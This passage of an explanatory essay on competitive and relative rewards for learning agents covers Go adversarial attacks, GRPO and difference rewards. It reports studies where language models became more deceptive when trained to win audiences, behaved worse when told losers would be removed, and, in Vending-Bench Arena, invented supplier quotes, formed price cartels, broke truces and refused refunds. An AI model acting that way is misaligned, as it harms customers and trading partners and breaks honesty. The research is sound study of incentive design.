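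Over the nine rounds, each defender could generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and each adversary could beat all the earlier defenders. By that measure, both sides kept improving. But the separately trained adversary beat the final defender with less than 5% as much computing power in training, so success against every past opponent was a poor guide to success against the next one. The defence still had some value, since the final defender was harder to attack than the original KataGo when it searched more.

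The vision transformer also lost, which suggests that KataGo's type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation, because a program may have little incentive to explore when its opponent plays and reasons the same way. They reached this by elimination and did not compare self-play with another way of training. In their experiments, networks trained against attacks saw many examples of dangerous rings but still failed on variations that amateurs handle easily. A wider choice of opponents may therefore not be enough if the network doesn't generalise from those examples.

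These tests cover networks up to May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable KataGo's later networks are. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make attacks impractical to find.

### Does self-play lead to unexploitable play?

One defence of self-play is that these weaknesses come from stopping training too soon. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit an agent that plays its part of a Nash equilibrium. If the agent earns v on average in equilibrium, it earns at least v on average against any opponent, because the opponent can't gain by changing strategy and the agent loses only what its opponent gains.

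Wang and colleagues acknowledge that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium. The classic example is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. Each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. The players' average behaviour approaches equilibrium if the game is zero-sum with two players and finitely many strategies, and if every reply is exactly the best one.

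In the three-player table, fictitious play keeps moving from one strategy to the next, but over time it uses A, B and C equally often. That mixture breaks even against every opponent, whereas the most recent strategy on its own always loses to one of the others.

KataGo's training is far from this ideal. Go has too many possible strategies for a program to find an exact best reply, and KataGo plays against itself, not against the average of its whole history. Wang and colleagues discuss an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that cycles become rarer in games like Go as players become more skilled. But KataGo, its adversary and an amateur form a cycle, so even a superhuman player can be part of one.

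More recent theory covers some simpler games. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) studies impartial combinatorial games, in which players take turns, chance plays no part and both players have the same moves available. Go is not impartial, because each player places stones of a different colour.

Play that converges until no opponent can exploit it may also fall short of the designer's goal, because convergence can't make winning the same as meeting that goal. If A, B and C are the only strategies, the equilibrium mixture has an average objective fitness of 12.3, while always playing C would give 16.

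With more than two players, even an equilibrium of a zero-sum game doesn't give this protection. Suppose three players each choose left or right. If one differs from the other two, it gives each of them 1 point, and if all three agree, no points change hands. When each player tosses its own coin, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and everyone averages zero. But if two players agree to follow the same coin, the third is the odd one out half the time whatever it does, and it loses 1 point on average. OpenAI Five avoids this problem at τ = 1 because the heroes on each team share a single reward, so the ten heroes effectively act as two players.

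A game whose rewards don't have a fixed total may have several equilibria, some much worse than others. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt the stag together and 1 each if both catch hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets −5 and the other gets 3. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to catch hares.

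Suppose each hunter starts with a random probability of choosing the stag and gradually adjusts it towards whatever earns more. The stag earns more only if the other hunter chooses it more than 6/7 of the time. If both start below that level, both drift towards hares, so their chance of ending up with the stag is at most 1 − (6/7)², or about 27%. If a deserted hunter gets −100 instead of −5, the limit falls to 2%. In simulations with a standard learning method, Tang and colleagues found that the hunters rarely reached the stag equilibrium.

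It worked better to train hunters on many randomly changed payoffs and then keep the pair that did best with the original ones. Ten such attempts provably find the stag equilibrium with a probability of at least 99%. The method depends on choosing the pair by the payoffs the hunters get, not by which hunter beats the other.

Making the stag hunt zero-sum would not help. Each agent would then do better to desert, as with Tyssedal's hunters, so both would learn through self-play to hunt hares, a strategy no opponent could exploit.

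## Language models that compete for a ranking or an audience

A language model usually answers one user at a time and has no opponent, but its training methods often score each answer against other answers. People can also introduce comparison by copying the versions of a model that did best and dropping the rest, or by telling a model in its instructions that it is in a contest.

Training, selection and prompting give different kinds of evidence. Training changes the model, so behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. Selection changes which versions remain in use. A prompt does neither, so the model's response reflects what it had already learned about contests, mostly from text written by people.

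### Scoring answers against their group

The company DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

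Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58.

This is a relative reward, since the correct answer's advantage would fall to 1 if a second answer were also correct. But the model writes each answer without seeing the others, so no answer can make another worse. By the spillover condition, subtracting the mean therefore creates no incentive to harm other answers. It also removes a common shock, because a hard question lowers all four rewards together.

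Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the model learns because it gives some questions more weight than others. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. In a very large group, the division multiplies that question's influence on training by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 7.1 for one it gets right 98% of the time.

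Suppose a change to the model would raise its success on the first question by 2 percentage points and lower its success on the second by 1 point. Total accuracy would rise, but the weighted gain is 0.04 and the weighted loss is 0.07, so training would push against the change. The effect is small in small groups. With four answers per question, the weights of different questions vary by less than 10%, because four answers to a very easy question are usually all correct, and then they have no influence on training.

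### Rewards that are ranks

A designer can also discard the scores and reward only the order. If a judge ranks four answers and each place earns a fixed reward, four poor answers earn the same rewards as four excellent ones. Ranking can help when the scores are too coarse to separate good answers, since four equal rewards give GRPO no training signal. But when four answers are nearly identical, the one ranked first still gets the full reward for first place, even if the judge's reason for preferring it was arbitrary.

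Publishers often rewrite their web pages to appear higher in search results. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to act as publishers, using ranks from a simulated search engine. The models received the search engine's ranking of the documents but not the scores behind it.

The researchers produced the training data in two ways. In one, a model wrote several versions of a document, and the ranking program ordered them. In the other, copies of the same model competed over several rounds, revising their documents after seeing each ranking. With either kind of data, the researchers trained the model to make the top-ranked document more likely and the bottom-ranked one less likely. The trained models consistently outranked models that had only been prompted, including under ranking programs not used in their training.

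The ranking programs score each document separately, by how closely it matches the search query. A publisher therefore can't sabotage a rival by lowering its score, and can move up the ranking only by raising its own. The score is still a proxy for usefulness to the person searching. Each contest began with a short document that three human judges had considered relevant to the query, so a rewrite that matches the query more closely need not be more useful.

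When copies of a language model compete over several rounds, the training data comes from a form of self-play. The copies can learn from one another's documents but can't interfere with them. Zero-sum self-play gives the model more ways to do harm if the copies talk to each other. For example, if two copies argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, a copy benefits from making a false claim that the other can't refute.

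That skill is welcome in a poker player, since misleading an opponent is part of poker, but not when the designer wants the judge to reach the truth. As in other self-play, the designer couldn't detect this problem from win rates.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The researchers instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

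For each item, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose one. El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced it. The second method, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

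El and Zou then used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for deception and other harmful content. They report that sales rose 6.3% with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, votes rose 4.9% with 22.3% more disinformation, and engagement rose 7.5% with 188.6% more disinformation.

The gains are percentage points above an even split. For example, a trained model that competed with its untrained version for the same customers won about 56.3% of their choices. The increases in deception and disinformation are relative, and some start from very low rates. The pairs for sales and votes also combine results from different training runs. Each row in the table covers one combination of model and method, and the arrows show the share of messages with the problem before and after training.

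| Model and method | Sales gain | Deceptive pitches | Vote gain | Statements with disinformation | Engagement gain | Posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |
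| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The evidence that training made sales pitches more deceptive is weak. The 14.0% increase amounts to about three more deceptive pitches among 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of those runs it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. Deception also can't explain much of the gain in sales. Even if the three extra pitches had won every customer instead of half of them, they would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to the 5.9-point gain.

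The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much clearer, from about 17 posts to 49, and each run of the check gave almost the same result. But the same kind of training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts while making them more popular. The check also counted any number that did not appear in the source as disinformation. For example, it counted a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article's figure was at least 78.

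El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. On average, deceptive pitches rose by 18.0% and populist language in campaign statements rose by 19.3%. But disinformation in the statements did not change, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

Real people also preferred the product descriptions from the Llama model trained with text feedback, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

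### Whether comparison caused the deception

El and Zou attribute the harmful behaviour to competition, but they report no run with an absolute reward. In such a run, each simulated customer would see one pitch and decide whether to buy the product, and the model would train on the pitches that persuaded most customers. One of the trained models claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. That claim could attract a customer even without a second pitch to compare it with.

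If deception rose as much in that run, the cause would be rewarding approval from an audience that can't check what it reads. The simulated customers saw only the pitches and never received the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and punish invented claims. Another useful control would be to train a model on messages chosen at random, to show how much of the change comes from training on its own writing.

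Changing the comparison weight α would not settle the question either, because the simulated customers had to buy one of the two products. If 20 customers choose and x of them buy the first product, the other 20 − x buy the second. The first seller's reward is then

x − α(20 − x) = (1 + α)x − 20α,

which is highest when x is highest for any α above −1. A seller who cares only about its own sales and a seller who wants to beat its rival would write the same pitch.

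The two incentives would lead to different pitches if customers could also buy nothing. Suppose a pitch says that the rival's type of case damages watches, which puts 6 customers off the rival's product and 2 off the seller's own. An absolute reward would fall by 2, while a relative reward with α = 1 would rise by 4. An experiment that let customers buy nothing could show whether comparison adds anything to the ordinary incentive to tell customers what they want to hear.

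### Telling models that the loser will be removed

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had groups of language models discuss a task over several rounds, with each model seeing the others' earlier proposals. In the competitive version, they used a prompt that described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser would receive no benefits and be "removed from the platform". The prompt also described completing the task as the models' first priority. The contest existed only in the prompt, since the researchers did not train the models or select among them.

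The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4, all leading models in mid-2025. Another language model rated their conduct for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and attacks on others. In some runs, a separate model acted as a fair judge and commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and novelty after every round.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat of removal with a fair judge |
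|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difficult search questions: competitive conduct | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions: factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Open research questions: competitive conduct | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: competitive conduct | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

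The threat made the models behave worse on every task, especially those with no single correct answer. Boasting accounted for most of the increase in bad behaviour, followed by inflammatory language and attacks. Flattery hardly increased, except when Ma and colleagues used a judge that favoured certain models whatever they proposed.

With a fair judge, the models behaved better and made fewer false claims in their essays and answers to the open questions. But their accuracy on the search questions fell by half, to well below its level in an ordinary debate. Accuracy also fell in a group of ten models, from 0.23 to 0.10, so polite debate is a poor sign that the answers are right. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge and discouraged the guesses that hard searches sometimes require.

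The results show that describing a contest can change how models talk, but they don't show which part of the description causes the change. The prompt mentions a single winner, which makes the stated reward relative, but it also includes a threat of removal. A model could face removal for missing a fixed target even with no rivals.

### Separating the threat from the comparison

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested a threat of this kind in *MemeEconomy*. They had ten language models choose memes about news events and post them to simulated online communities, where posts earn points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented an invented claim about a public figure as fact. Moderators removed 30% of harmful posts, and the agents that posted them lost karma. As in the debates, the researchers only prompted the models.

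In solo runs with three of the models, Sakib and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt separately. Telling a model to pursue karma aggressively, using threatening language, or raising the karma target did not increase its harmful choices. When the prompt added that the model would be eliminated if it missed the target, the share of harmful choices rose from 29.6% to 38.8%. The size of this increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 17 percentage points.

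The target was a fixed amount of karma, so the reward did not depend on how an agent compared with others. The threat of removal can therefore make conduct worse even without such a comparison, and it may explain much of what happened in the debates.

In another test, Sakib and colleagues kept the events and the pressure the same but had each model advise a client instead of playing for itself. All three models chose harmful memes more often as advisers, by an average of 9 percentage points, so concern for their own survival may not explain these choices.

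### A tournament that the least harmful agents won

Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which all ten models played at once and could see one another's karma. The three that chose harmful memes least often, in 22% to 23% of rounds, took the top three places. The two that chose them most often, in 88% and 92% of rounds, took the bottom two. Nine of the ten would have finished with more karma if their harmful choices had earned what their own harmless, funny ones typically did.

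This is evidence against the idea that competition always favours harmful behaviour, but the outcome depends on payoffs that the researchers chose. If b is a meme's basic value, a funny meme in a suitable community earns 6b. A harmful one earns 6b if it stays up and loses 4b if moderators remove it, so its expected value is

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b.

The basic values of harmful memes were slightly higher, but not enough to make up for this. The best harmful option was worth 2,854 points on average, and the best funny one 5,425. Harmful memes would have been competitive only if moderators had removed fewer than about 9% of them. Agents also earned less karma when several posted to the same community in the same round, so a post could reduce a rival's karma earnings, but harmless memes had the same effect. An agent trying to rank first therefore had the same reason to avoid harmful memes as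 one trying only to earn more karma.

Competing had no consistent effect on how often the models chose harmful memes. Six of the ten chose them more often in the tournament than in their solo runs without pressure, four chose them less often, and the average rose from 43% to 46%. Models below the median position chose them about as often (37.8%) as models above it (37.2%), although contestants who are behind often have more to gain from a risky choice.

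### Competing vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, gives models more ways to affect one another's results. It is based on Vending-Bench 2, a solo test in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the solo score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know the others are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which.

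News reports differ on which test produced the record average of $11,182 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attribute it to the competitive test, Arena. The Japanese site TechFeed attributes it to the solo test and gives Arena balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

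The $11,182 almost certainly comes from the solo test. TechFeed describes it as an average of five runs, which matches Epoch AI's description of that test. TechRepublic also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena, which would make little sense if Opus 5 had the highest average final balance there.

TechRepublic, citing Andon Labs, reports that in the Arena Opus 5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and that it proposed or joined agreements to coordinate prices. It broke 11 truces with its rivals across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once recognised that fixing prices could violate American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors. The models could report one another to the management, but they received only an automatic reply and no action followed.

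Other Claude models have behaved similarly, though not to the same degree. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but did so less than earlier models and also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

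Andon Labs used these models as released and gave them only a prompt, so the Arena did not train them to collude. The Arena also scores each model on its own balance, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, and this absolute reward makes price agreements attractive.

Suppose three models each run a machine that earns $20 a day in a price war and $30 a day if all three keep to a minimum price. A model rewarded for its own profit gains $10 a day from the agreement. If each model were instead rewarded for its own profit minus the average profit of the other two, its reward would be zero with or without the agreement, as it was for the two firms at α = 1. A purely relative score would therefore remove the motive for a cartel that includes every seller, and customers would benefit from the lower prices.

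A relative score would also strengthen the incentive to break a truce. If one model undercuts the agreed price and earns $45 while the other two fall to $15 each, its absolute reward rises by $15 and its relative reward rises from zero to $30. Because both rewards rise, the broken truces are consistent with either motive.

The models' instructions may have given them reasons both to make money and to outrank the others. TechRepublic describes their task as making more money than the other models. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the web notes titled *Andon Labs* quote a prompt saying that only the most profitable agents would continue and that "the others will be shut down." That prompt adds a reward for rank to a score based on each model's own balance. To find out how much each reward contributes, Andon Labs would have to run the same models with and without that sentence.

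A seller with no rivals can also raise its balance by deceiving suppliers and refusing refunds, since a false quote can get it cheaper stock and a refused refund lets it keep the customer's money. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so refusing refunds wasn't necessary for success.

### Selection among agents that don't know the rules

Competition can also change how a population of models behaves when none of them tries to win. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) selected among prompts without training the model. Each population had 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with large numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task.

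Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer it submitted, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Bankrupt agents left the market. The researchers replaced each one by picking one of the five most profitable agents at random and having the model write a variation of that agent's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rules or how they had done.

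| Measure | Round 1, both markets | Round 25, fines for mistakes | Round 25, charges for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% | 94% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer | about 310 | 443 | 160 |

Both markets began with similar pressure, with the average agent losing a little over 200 units a round. Prompts that led the model to work through the calculation survived in the market where mistakes were expensive. In the market where tokens were expensive, short answers survived and accuracy fell to 10%. Rewriting the prompts doesn't explain that fall, because accuracy ended at 67% in a third version where the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

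The comparison in this market does no harm by itself. An agent's own balance determines whether it goes bankrupt, and rivals affect only whose prompt the researchers copy. No agent can reduce another's income, so the five most profitable agents are the ones that best suit the payment rule. Accuracy fell because it required tokens and the second market paid nothing for it. An owner who ran a single agent and kept whichever prompt earned the most under the same rule would probably also get short, wrong answers.

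## Choosing a comparison that agents cannot move

The warehouse owner subtracted the second robot's count to allow for slack hours. The robots then learned to block each other, because each could lower the other's count. A better comparison would still allow for slack hours but use a reference point that neither robot can affect. By the spillover condition, subtracting a number that an agent can't affect leaves its best action unchanged.

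| Reference point | What it filters out | Who can move it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers in the same system | Luck that the peers share | Any agent that affects the peers | Agents harm peers or withhold help |
| A fixed standard | Nothing that varies | Only the designer | It becomes too easy or too hard when conditions change |
| The agent's own past | Lasting differences in ability or location | The agent itself | Agents hold back now to make later rewards easier |
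| Frozen or varied opponents | Shared luck | Any agent that affects the opponents' results | Agents harm the opponents or learn only their weaknesses |
| Peers on separate copies of the task | Luck that the copies share | No agent alone, but all of them by agreement | Agents agree to slack, or the copies have different luck |
| The designer's goal without the agent's action | Whatever the others would achieve anyway | No agent, if the estimate is right | The estimate is wrong |

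### Standards, records and frozen opponents

Suppose the owner rewards each robot for the parcels it moves above a fixed standard of 90 an hour. A robot that moves 90 parcels instead of 100 because it blocks the aisle loses the reward for 10 parcels, and it gains nothing from slowing its peer. But in a slack hour, both robots appear to perform badly because there are few parcels to move. The owner can instead tie the standard to something that varies with conditions and that the robots can't affect, such as the number of orders that arrive each hour. This works as long as slow deliveries don't drive customers away, which would reduce orders and lower the standard.

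Comparing a robot with its own past count needs no outside data, but the robot controls that count. If each week's reward is this week's count minus last week's, the counts in between cancel out, and the rewards for ten weeks add up to the tenth week's count minus the count from the week before the scheme began. A robot that idles for nine weeks and works in the tenth earns the same total as one that works throughout. If the owner subtracts only half of last week's count, an extra parcel adds 1 to this week's reward and takes 0.5 from next week's, so the robot keeps half of the incentive.

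Freezing an opponent's program doesn't help if the opponent still works in the same aisles. Blocking raises a robot's score by 20 whether its frozen opponent keeps clear or blocks, so training against a mixture of the two programs would still reward blocking. Because a frozen opponent never learns to block back, the gain is permanent. Training against varied opponents addresses a different problem, in which an agent learns to exploit one opponent's weaknesses, and the attacks on KataGo suggest it is only a partial solution.

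### Separate copies with the same luck

If the two robots work in separate buildings that receive the same orders, neither can block the other, and the comparison still removes the effect of slack hours. GRPO makes the same kind of comparison when it scores a language model's answers to one question against each other.

The copies must share their luck. If two agents' luck is unrelated, a designer needs about a hundred times as many pairs of runs to measure a small difference between them as when they share the larger part of their luck. This figure uses the amounts of luck assumed for the foragers.

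In a simulation, the designer can give two runs the same luck by using the same random numbers in both. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) traces this method to work on simulation in 1992 and on learning programs in 2000. It applies the method to training language-model agents by comparing their choices under the same random draws.

Separate copies don't prevent collusion. If two robots in different buildings can communicate, both can slow down while keeping the difference between their counts at zero. Separate copies also don't stop an agent from gambling if the reward depends on rank. And agents in separate copies don't learn to work together, so robots trained in separate buildings might get in each other's way when the owner puts them in the same building.

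### The difference reward

A designer who needs the agents to share a system can compare what happened with what would have happened without one agent's action. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, develop this idea for large groups of learning programs. Let aᵢ be agent i's action, a₋ᵢ everyone else's actions, and c a fixed default, such as doing nothing. The difference reward is

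Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(c, a₋ᵢ).

The agent's own action doesn't appear in the second term, because c has taken its place. If the agent switches from a to a′ while the others' actions stay the same, the second term cancels:

Dᵢ(a′) − Dᵢ(a) = G(a′, a₋ᵢ) − G(a, a₋ᵢ).

The agent therefore gains exactly as much as the designer does. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if an agent's reward and the designer's goal always rise and fall together. They call the difference reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

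In the warehouse, suppose the default is to switch the first robot off, and the second robot then moves 100 parcels. If the first robot keeps clear, its difference reward is 200 − 100 = 100. If it blocks the aisle, the reward is 160 − 100 = 60. Blocking now lowers its reward by 40, which matches the owner's loss of 40 parcels, whereas under the old score blocking raised its reward by 20.

When the designer's goal is the sum of the agents' results and an idle agent produces nothing, the difference reward equals an agent's own result plus its total spillover on the others. Without spillovers, it is an absolute reward. A relative reward counts spillovers with the opposite sign, so it rewards an agent for harming others.

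The designer could also give every agent G itself as its reward, which is factored too, but G is noisier than the difference reward. Suppose 100 robots work without affecting one another, and each one's hourly count has a standard deviation of 10 parcels. The total then has a standard deviation of 100, so a robot that finds a way to move 5 more parcels an hour will hardly see the effect in the total. The difference reward varies only with the robot's own count, so the robot needs about a hundredth as many hours to detect the improvement.

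The difference reward removes the other agents' contributions, but not luck that affects the agent's own. If a slow hour cuts a robot's output from 100 to 60, its difference reward falls by 40 too. The owner can correct for this by also subtracting the number of orders, or any other measure of demand that the robot can't affect.

An agent's reward must depend to some extent on the other agents. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of two agents that each choose a number, where the designer wants the product of the two to be large. An agent whose reward depended only on its own number would learn easily, but whether raising that number increases or decreases the product depends on the sign of the other number.

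Aligned rewards can also leave a group stuck at a poor outcome. In an equilibrium with difference rewards, no agent can raise G by changing only its own action, though several agents might raise it by changing together. In the version of the stag hunt that Tang and colleagues used, the hunters' payoffs total 8 if both hunt the stag, 2 if both hunt hares and −2 if one hunts the stag and the other hunts hares. When both are hunting hares, a hunter who switches alone lowers the total and therefore its own difference reward, so neither has an incentive to switch.

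### Two firms with a difference reward

In the market where the price is 100 − q₁ − q₂ and each unit costs 10 to make, suppose the designer wants the largest joint profit, as someone who owned both firms would. Then

G = (90 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂).

If firm 1 had made nothing and firm 2 had still made q₂, joint profit would have been (90 − q₂)q₂. Subtracting this gives

D₁ = (90 − q₁ − 2q₂)q₁.

This is firm 1's own profit minus q₁q₂, the profit firm 2 loses because firm 1's output lowers the price. Subtracting this loss works like a corrective tax. Firm 1's reward is highest where 90 − 2q₁ − 2q₂ = 0, so total output is 45, as it was at α = −1, and joint profit is 45 × 45 = 2,025.

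Firm 2's condition is the same equation, so every division of the 45 units is an equilibrium. The owner is indifferent between these divisions, but each firm prefers to make more, because a firm that makes q units gets a reward of q². If each makes 22.5, both get about 506. If firm 1 makes 30 and firm 2 makes 15, they get 900 and 225. If one firm commits to making all 45, its rival can do no better than to make nothing, and the committed firm gets 2,025.

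A difference reward promotes whatever goal G the designer chooses. If G is total surplus instead of joint profit, the firms sell 90 units at cost, as they did at α = 1.

The calculation also needs an unobserved price, the one at which firm 2 would have sold its output if firm 1 had made nothing. Suppose the designer believes that each unit lowers the price by 0.5 when the true effect is 1. The designer then underestimates this price by an amount that grows with firm 1's output, so firm 1 can move its own reference point. In equilibrium each firm makes 25.7 units, and joint profit is about 1,984, still well above the 1,800 that the firms earn with absolute rewards. Even a rough estimate can therefore be useful.

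### Choosing a night at the bar

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the difference reward on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur about people who enjoy a bar only when it isn't too crowded. Each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights every week, and learns from the rewards it got in earlier weeks. A night with x visitors is worth

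x × e^(−x/6),

which is highest, at about 2.2, when six people come. The designer's goal is the week's total. There are four times as many agents as the seven nights can hold comfortably, so the best arrangement sends six people on each of six nights and crowds the other 132 into the seventh, for a total of about 13.2.

Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards. One divided each night's value equally among the agents who came, another gave every agent the week's total, and the third was the difference reward, with staying at home as the default. They also ran a version in which only one night of the week had any value.

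| Reward | Week's total in a typical run, after 2,000 weeks | Weeks to reach the best result, all nights equal | Weeks to reach the best result, one valuable night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | 3.25 | Never, and results worsened | Never, and results worsened |
| The week's total | 6.01 | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Fewer than 220 | About 250 |

Equal shares fail because they reward agents for leaving the crowded night. On a night with x people, each visitor's share is e^(−x/6), which is 0.37 for six people and almost nothing for 132. Agents therefore move to the quiet nights until about 24 people come every night and each gets 0.02. Under the difference reward, a seventh visitor on a quiet night would lower that night's value by about 0.03 and so receive −0.03. Staying on the crowded night gives a reward of roughly zero, so the agent stays.

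The equal share is not a relative reward, since it involves no comparison between agents. In the bar example, removing the comparison would not be enough, because agents with absolute rewards also ignore the harm they do to others.

The number of agents mattered most when every agent received the week's total as its reward. In the version with one valuable night, after 2,000 weeks, that reward worked well in small groups but less well as the group grew, because each agent had more trouble finding its own effect in the total. Results with the difference reward were nearly the same at every size, while the equal share always did badly. The difference reward also requires less information, since it depends only on attendance on the night the agent chose.

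The bar is an easy case in two respects. The designer knows the formula for a night's value and can easily calculate what the night would have been worth with one fewer visitor, and the agents affect one another only slightly.

### When the counterfactual leaves something out

The proof that agents can't move the subtracted term holds only if the designer replaces everything that depends on the agent's action, including other agents' reactions. Wolpert and Tumer built a version of the bar problem to show what happens otherwise. Each leader has two followers, who always go on the same night as their leader, whatever they would have picked.

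Suppose a leader and two followers each go out on night 0 or night 1, and the followers always copy the leader. The outcome is worth 1 to the designer if all three go on night 1, and 0 if they all go on night 0. The designer's formula also assigns a value of 2 to the leader going on night 0 and the followers on night 1, though this can never happen. The leader's reward is the value of the actual outcome minus the value with its choice replaced by night 0. If the designer forgets that the followers copy the leader and replaces only the leader's choice, the leader receives 1 − 2 = −1 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, so it learns to choose the wrong night. If the designer replaces the followers' choices too, the leader receives 1 for night 1 and chooses it.

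In the simulations, Wolpert and Tumer began with random guesses about which agents influenced each other. When they chose payoffs to make wrong guesses as harmful as possible, results started badly and got worse. After 500 weeks, a program corrected the guesses by looking for agents whose attendance moved together, and the group soon reached the best result. With random payoffs, the correction first made results worse and then led to the best outcome. The method depends on correlated attendance being a sign of influence, so agents that go on the same night for some other reason could cause it to make wrong corrections.

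An agent may also be able to affect the data used for the estimate. Suppose the warehouse owner estimates what the second robot would do alone by counting its parcels while the first robot recharges. The first robot could leave a pallet in the aisle before it goes to the charger. If the second robot then moves 70 parcels instead of 100, the first robot's apparent contribution rises by 30, so it can raise its own reward even though the formula is still called a difference reward.

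### Counterfactuals in teams of language models

Several recent methods apply the same idea to teams of language models. As with group pay, rewarding every member for the team's final answer lets a member leave the work to the rest. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) therefore credits each agent by comparing the team's result with its result without that agent. In tests on pairs where one model reasons about a mathematics problem and the other solves it, this method often improved the pairs' reasoning, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

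*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, notes that to compute a difference reward, the designer must either rerun the task or use a model of it. Rerunning is practical for some language-model teams. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that when the written record contains everything that matters about the team's situation, the designer can go back to one agent's turn, substitute another choice and let the team continue from there. The counterfactual then includes the other agents' reactions, which avoids the mistake in the leader–follower problem.

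According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), judging each message by its counterfactual takes more computing time as the number of messages and the length of the record grow. The method is harder to use when a team acts on the outside world, because nobody can rerun a customer's reaction, for example, to see what would have happened otherwise.

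### Giving others' results a positive weight

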